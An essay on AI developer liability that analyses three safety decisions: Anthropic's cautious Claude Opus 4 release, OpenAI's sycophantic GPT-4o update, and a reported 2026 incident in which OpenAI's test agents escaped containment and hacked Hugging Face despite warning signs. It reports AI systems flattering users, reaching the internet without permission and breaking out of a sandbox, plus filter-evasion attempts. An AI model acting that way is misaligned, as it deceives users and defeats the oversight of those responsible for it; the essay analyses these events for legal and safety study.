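Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of safety decisions that they made on uncertain evidence. Three of these decisions are described in enough detail to show how the liability rules would treat real choices, as well as those of the invented company with the inconclusive biology tests. The companies decided what to include in the accounts. A decision that turned out badly may still have been careful when the company made it.

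### Anthropic adds protections before it knows whether it needs them

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established how much the model could help someone make a weapon. The company's frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for models that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that cross it need stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

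According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the new model did clearly better than its predecessor on proxy tests for parts of weapon-making. Some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Neither finding settled whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the company explained that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to the threshold.

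Anthropic could have released the model with its ordinary protections, held it back until the evaluation was complete, or released only Claude Sonnet 4, a companion model it judged to be well short of the threshold. Instead, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, with filters that screen conversations for help with biological weapons, continued monitoring, and rewards for outsiders who report ways around the filters. These protections use extra computing power and block some legitimate questions. The company kept the option of removing them if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

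The company had started preparing after launching the previous model, which was below the threshold but had improved on some of the same tests. A court that looked at the whole history, as the Supreme Court did in *Barnes*, would find evidence in the company's favor that it would miss by looking only at the day of release.

Anthropic wrote that its first version of the protections would "almost certainly not be perfect", and that testers had found a small number of potentially effective ways around the filters, which it had then fixed. It left out details of the attacks that worried it most to avoid helping anyone attempt them.

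Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* leaves some doubt about whether the company had a choice. It says the policy requires the higher level of protection, ASL-3, unless Anthropic has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. But it also calls the decision proactive and says the policy allows more protection than the company is sure it needs. Releasing the model with ordinary protections would have broken Anthropic's own rules if the policy required ASL-3, but not if the policy only allowed it.

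### OpenAI trusts the numbers over its testers

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it launched an update to GPT-4o. Results on its standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured it.

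The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". It could have delayed the update, written a test for sycophancy, or offered the update first to volunteers who would give feedback. OpenAI said afterward that it would add sycophancy tests, let testers' impressions block a launch, and in some cases offer updates to volunteers first.

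The users' approval was weak evidence, because people tend to like flattery. Either a better model or a more flattering one could have produced it. OpenAI later acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and that its trial did not measure the right things.

The testers' vague impressions may have deserved more weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in 20 has a serious behavior problem, and that testers find half of the bad updates and a tenth of the good ones slightly off. A complaint would then raise the chance of a serious problem from 5% to about 21%. That would probably justify a week's delay but not abandoning the update. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and its decision is hard to judge without that figure.

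### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses for released models, because the test was meant to measure everything the models could do.

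Some warning signs came well before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says one internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to the company's own agents. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

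A service that the tests relied on failed on July 4, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The team fixed the weaknesses it had found, and testing resumed. The leaders of the response had not recognized the wider pattern in the earlier signs. Within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face, which announced an intrusion on July 16. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on July 21.

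OpenAI did not know beforehand how far the agents could get. It had tested the barriers around them, and the agents got through by exploiting previously unknown flaws. But it could have stopped the test in June, kept it closed in July until someone had reviewed all the earlier signs, or switched on its monitoring software, which read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI already used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

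This last alternative weakens the argument that the test required reduced safeguards. Testers have to remove filters that make a model refuse to hack, or they will underestimate what it can do, but they don't have to stop monitoring it.

In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, published an analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, so their review did not cover the decisions in May and June. OpenAI's two publications differ slightly on those decisions. The technical report says that with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying article says they "should have".

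### Five rules applied to the three decisions

Each liability rule matters only if someone has been harmed. The table therefore assumes that an attacker got around the protections on Claude Opus 4 and used its help in a biological attack, that the sycophantic GPT-4o encouraged a delusional user to attack a neighbor, and that the escaped agents shut down a hospital's computers and patients died. It shows how each developer would probably fare against the victims' claims, based only on the published accounts.

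| Rule | Claude Opus 4 release | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Probably wins, but a jury might have wanted a delay | Could go either way | Could go either way, with more evidence for the victims |
| Protection for decisions that were reasonable and in good faith | Probably protected | Same dispute as under negligence | Depends on whose knowledge counts |
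| Liability only for recklessness | Protected | Probably protected | Probably protected, unless somebody recognized the danger |
| Protection for following its own framework | Protected | Probably protected | Unclear, because the models were in internal testing |
| Strict liability | Pays if the model's help mattered | Pays if the update contributed | Pays |

Anthropic fares fairly well under negligence law for the Claude Opus 4 release because it took expensive precautions before it knew that it needed them. Victims would argue that it should have finished its evaluation before the release, and jurors might agree after a catastrophe. Anthropic could reply that the evaluation had no clear end date and that the filters addressed the danger whatever the result.

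The main issue in the GPT-4o case would be the missing test, which would have been a small burden compared with the possible harm to millions of users. OpenAI's best defense is foreseeability. It wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for very personal advice had not been a primary focus, so it might argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen violence against a third party. The victim would also have to show that the version of the model available during those few days made a difference. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, since that would discourage improvements. This rule would more clearly exclude evidence of OpenAI's new tests than its statement that the launch was a mistake.

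In the hospital case, the victims could cite as evidence the warnings of May, June and July, and a monitoring system that the company had built but not used on the tests. OpenAI could answer that each group of employees made a sensible decision with the information it had. That answer might not help much, because negligence law usually treats what employees learn in their work as known to their company. But a jury would still have to decide whether a careful company would have combined that information.

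A test of reasonableness and good faith adds little to these disputes, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone acted dishonestly. California's exception, as written, covers statements, so it would raise a different question. OpenAI's first statement described the test environment as "highly isolated". Five weeks later, the company reported that staff had seen an agent reach the internet in May. If the California ban applied, whether the exception protected OpenAI would depend on what the company knew when it made the first statement. OpenAI had also called its findings preliminary.

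Under a recklessness threshold, a company may avoid liability if one team sees the warning signs, another handles the alert and a third approves the restart, because no single person knew the risk and ignored it. Sending every warning to one responsible manager would make the company safer, but it would also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that someone was reckless. Recklessness rules therefore reward poor internal communication, unless courts combine what different employees knew.

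A compliance safe harbor based on the company's own framework would probably protect the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI seems to have run the tests that its process required. That process had no test for the problem that occurred. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* compares the launch with OpenAI's promises of "rigorous measurement" and safety "at every step", and concludes that the release was premature. Promises that general are almost impossible to break, so a company would rarely lose its protection over them.

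Under strict liability, Anthropic's caution would not protect it, but the hospital case would be much simpler. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Trahan's CLAIM Act, a House draft, would close that gap by making developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

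Illinois's SB 3444 would not have covered any of the three decisions, because none of them killed or seriously injured 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage. Even if the harm had been that large, OpenAI might not have qualified for the bill's protection. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires a developer to publish a report "at the time of the frontier model's release", and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. That would be an odd result, since testing a dangerous model in private is presumably better than selling it.

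OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so it might also have relied on the bill's paperwork exemption for models much like earlier ones. One of the lessons it drew afterward was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### Who could judge these decisions?

A court would need someone to say what a careful developer would have done with Anthropic's test results or OpenAI's alert. The people who know the most about this are employed by a few companies or depend on them. When Anthropic set up its protections, it consulted biosecurity specialists, partly at a meeting organized by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That was a sensible way to get advice, but a court looking for an independent expert on ASL-3 might find that many of the obvious candidates had already advised the company.

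The METR and Redwood review shows that outsiders can do this work if they have access. OpenAI let the reviewers speak to its staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Their explanation of the agents' motives differed from the one in OpenAI's first statement. But OpenAI chose the period they examined, and the review focused on the models' behavior, not on whether managers should have stopped the test.

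Unlike outside researchers, courts can order a company to hand over documents from any period. They can also appoint their own experts, though American judges seldom do. A judge could let an expert with METR's skills see everything from May onward. The process would take years, but it would answer the question that the voluntary review left open.

Government officials could also judge whether the decisions were reasonable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already called the incident the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*), but he did not consider whether each decision had been reasonable. An official with a political interest in blaming or excusing a company would make a poor judge of that, however well informed.

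### Should a developer's own rules set the standard?

Holding a developer to its own framework is one way around the shortage of independent experts. The company writes the framework before anything goes wrong, so hindsight can't affect its content. The people who write it know the technology, and a court can often check whether the company followed a specific rule without deciding whether the rule was wise.

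The three decisions suggest that treating a company's framework as the standard of care works only if its rules are specific and cover the right problem. Anthropic's policy required the stricter protections when evidence was inconclusive. OpenAI's review process had no rule about sycophancy. A court that accepted both frameworks as the standard would excuse companies for risks their frameworks missed, although finding such risks is a large part of what careful developers do.

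A company can also choose to promise very little. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from around the time of the Claude Opus 4 launch, pointed out that safety frameworks were voluntary in the United States. California now requires large developers to have one, but they still decide what it contains.

Comparing a developer with its competitors would not solve the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, said their own models had also hacked real systems during testing. But an American court can still fault a company for a weakness that its whole industry shares. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge behind the Hand formula, found a tugboat company at fault after its tugs towed barges into a storm without working radios that could have picked up a weather warning, even though most tug companies did not supply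 radios at the time. The monitoring that OpenAI had built but not used on its hacking tests is a close parallel to those radios.

Treating a framework as a minimum creates a different problem. If breaking its own rules counted as strong evidence of carelessness, a company would have a reason to write weaker ones. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 alert might have ended differently under such a rule, at least if it had ranked as severe. But a future plaintiff could easily ask whether staff followed the rule, and a competitor without a deadline would not face that question. Viscusi's car experiments suggest the same problem.

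A minimum set by someone outside the company would reduce this problem, because the company could not escape it by writing vaguer rules. Courts could then treat the company's stricter promises as evidence rather than as the legal standard.

### What claimants have learned so far

People are already suing AI developers for harm to users and third parties, mostly over OpenAI's chatbots. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints in two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. California's exception for honest and reasonable statements would not help OpenAI against these accusations, because the exception applies only to California's own ban.

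OpenAI disputes that it owes strangers a duty in such cases. A woman is suing it in a Florida federal court over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the judge agrees, the case could end before anyone examines OpenAI's internal decisions.

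The most advanced dispute over evidence concerns a mass shooting in February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence in California. The company had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police, and the attacker opened another. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 a federal judge refused to keep the attacker's conversations secret, except for passages that could help someone make weapons. The rest is due to become public on December 8.

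Those logs show the chatbot's replies, but not what OpenAI's staff thought about the banned account or why nobody called the police. Public reports don't establish whether the plaintiffs have obtained OpenAI's internal discussions. The plaintiffs could already have them, since evidence exchanged before trial often stays confidential until somebody files it in court.

Most of the evidence claimants have used publicly about internal safety decisions comes from the company itself or from former employees. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) tries to prove that OpenAI knew GPT-4o was dangerous by quoting the company's admission that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" and a warning from its top safety researchers that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". The states' October suits also cite OpenAI's disclosures about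 Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

These complaints are early evidence that candor may create liability. OpenAI still published its report on the Hugging Face incident after plaintiffs had quoted its account of the GPT-4o update. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so saying nothing would have been difficult. A company that discovers a similar problem before any outsider does could more easily keep quiet.

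One lawsuit alleges a decision closer to those a safe harbor would protect. According to Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, OpenAI's systems deactivated the account of a user whose chats had violent titles. A member of the safety team allegedly restored it the next day and called the deactivation a mistake. Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer who commented on the complaint, said a decision by a person with full information is "significantly harder to defend" than the AI's behavior. For safety teams, this means that adding human review also adds people whose judgment a jury can examine. Whether the employee's decision was reasonable depends on what the employee saw and how often such alerts are false, neither of which the complaint can establish.

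Courts can order developers to produce this kind of evidence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over staff messages and emails about its training data. The judge rejected most of the company's claims that the documents were confidential legal advice. Safety discussions would probably be no better protected unless lawyers ran them to give legal advice.

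State officials may obtain OpenAI's records before private plaintiffs do. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed the company in August for documents about the July intrusion, and other states have asked it to preserve its records. Those records might show what the staff on call knew on June 27 and why they let the test continue, which the published accounts don't explain.
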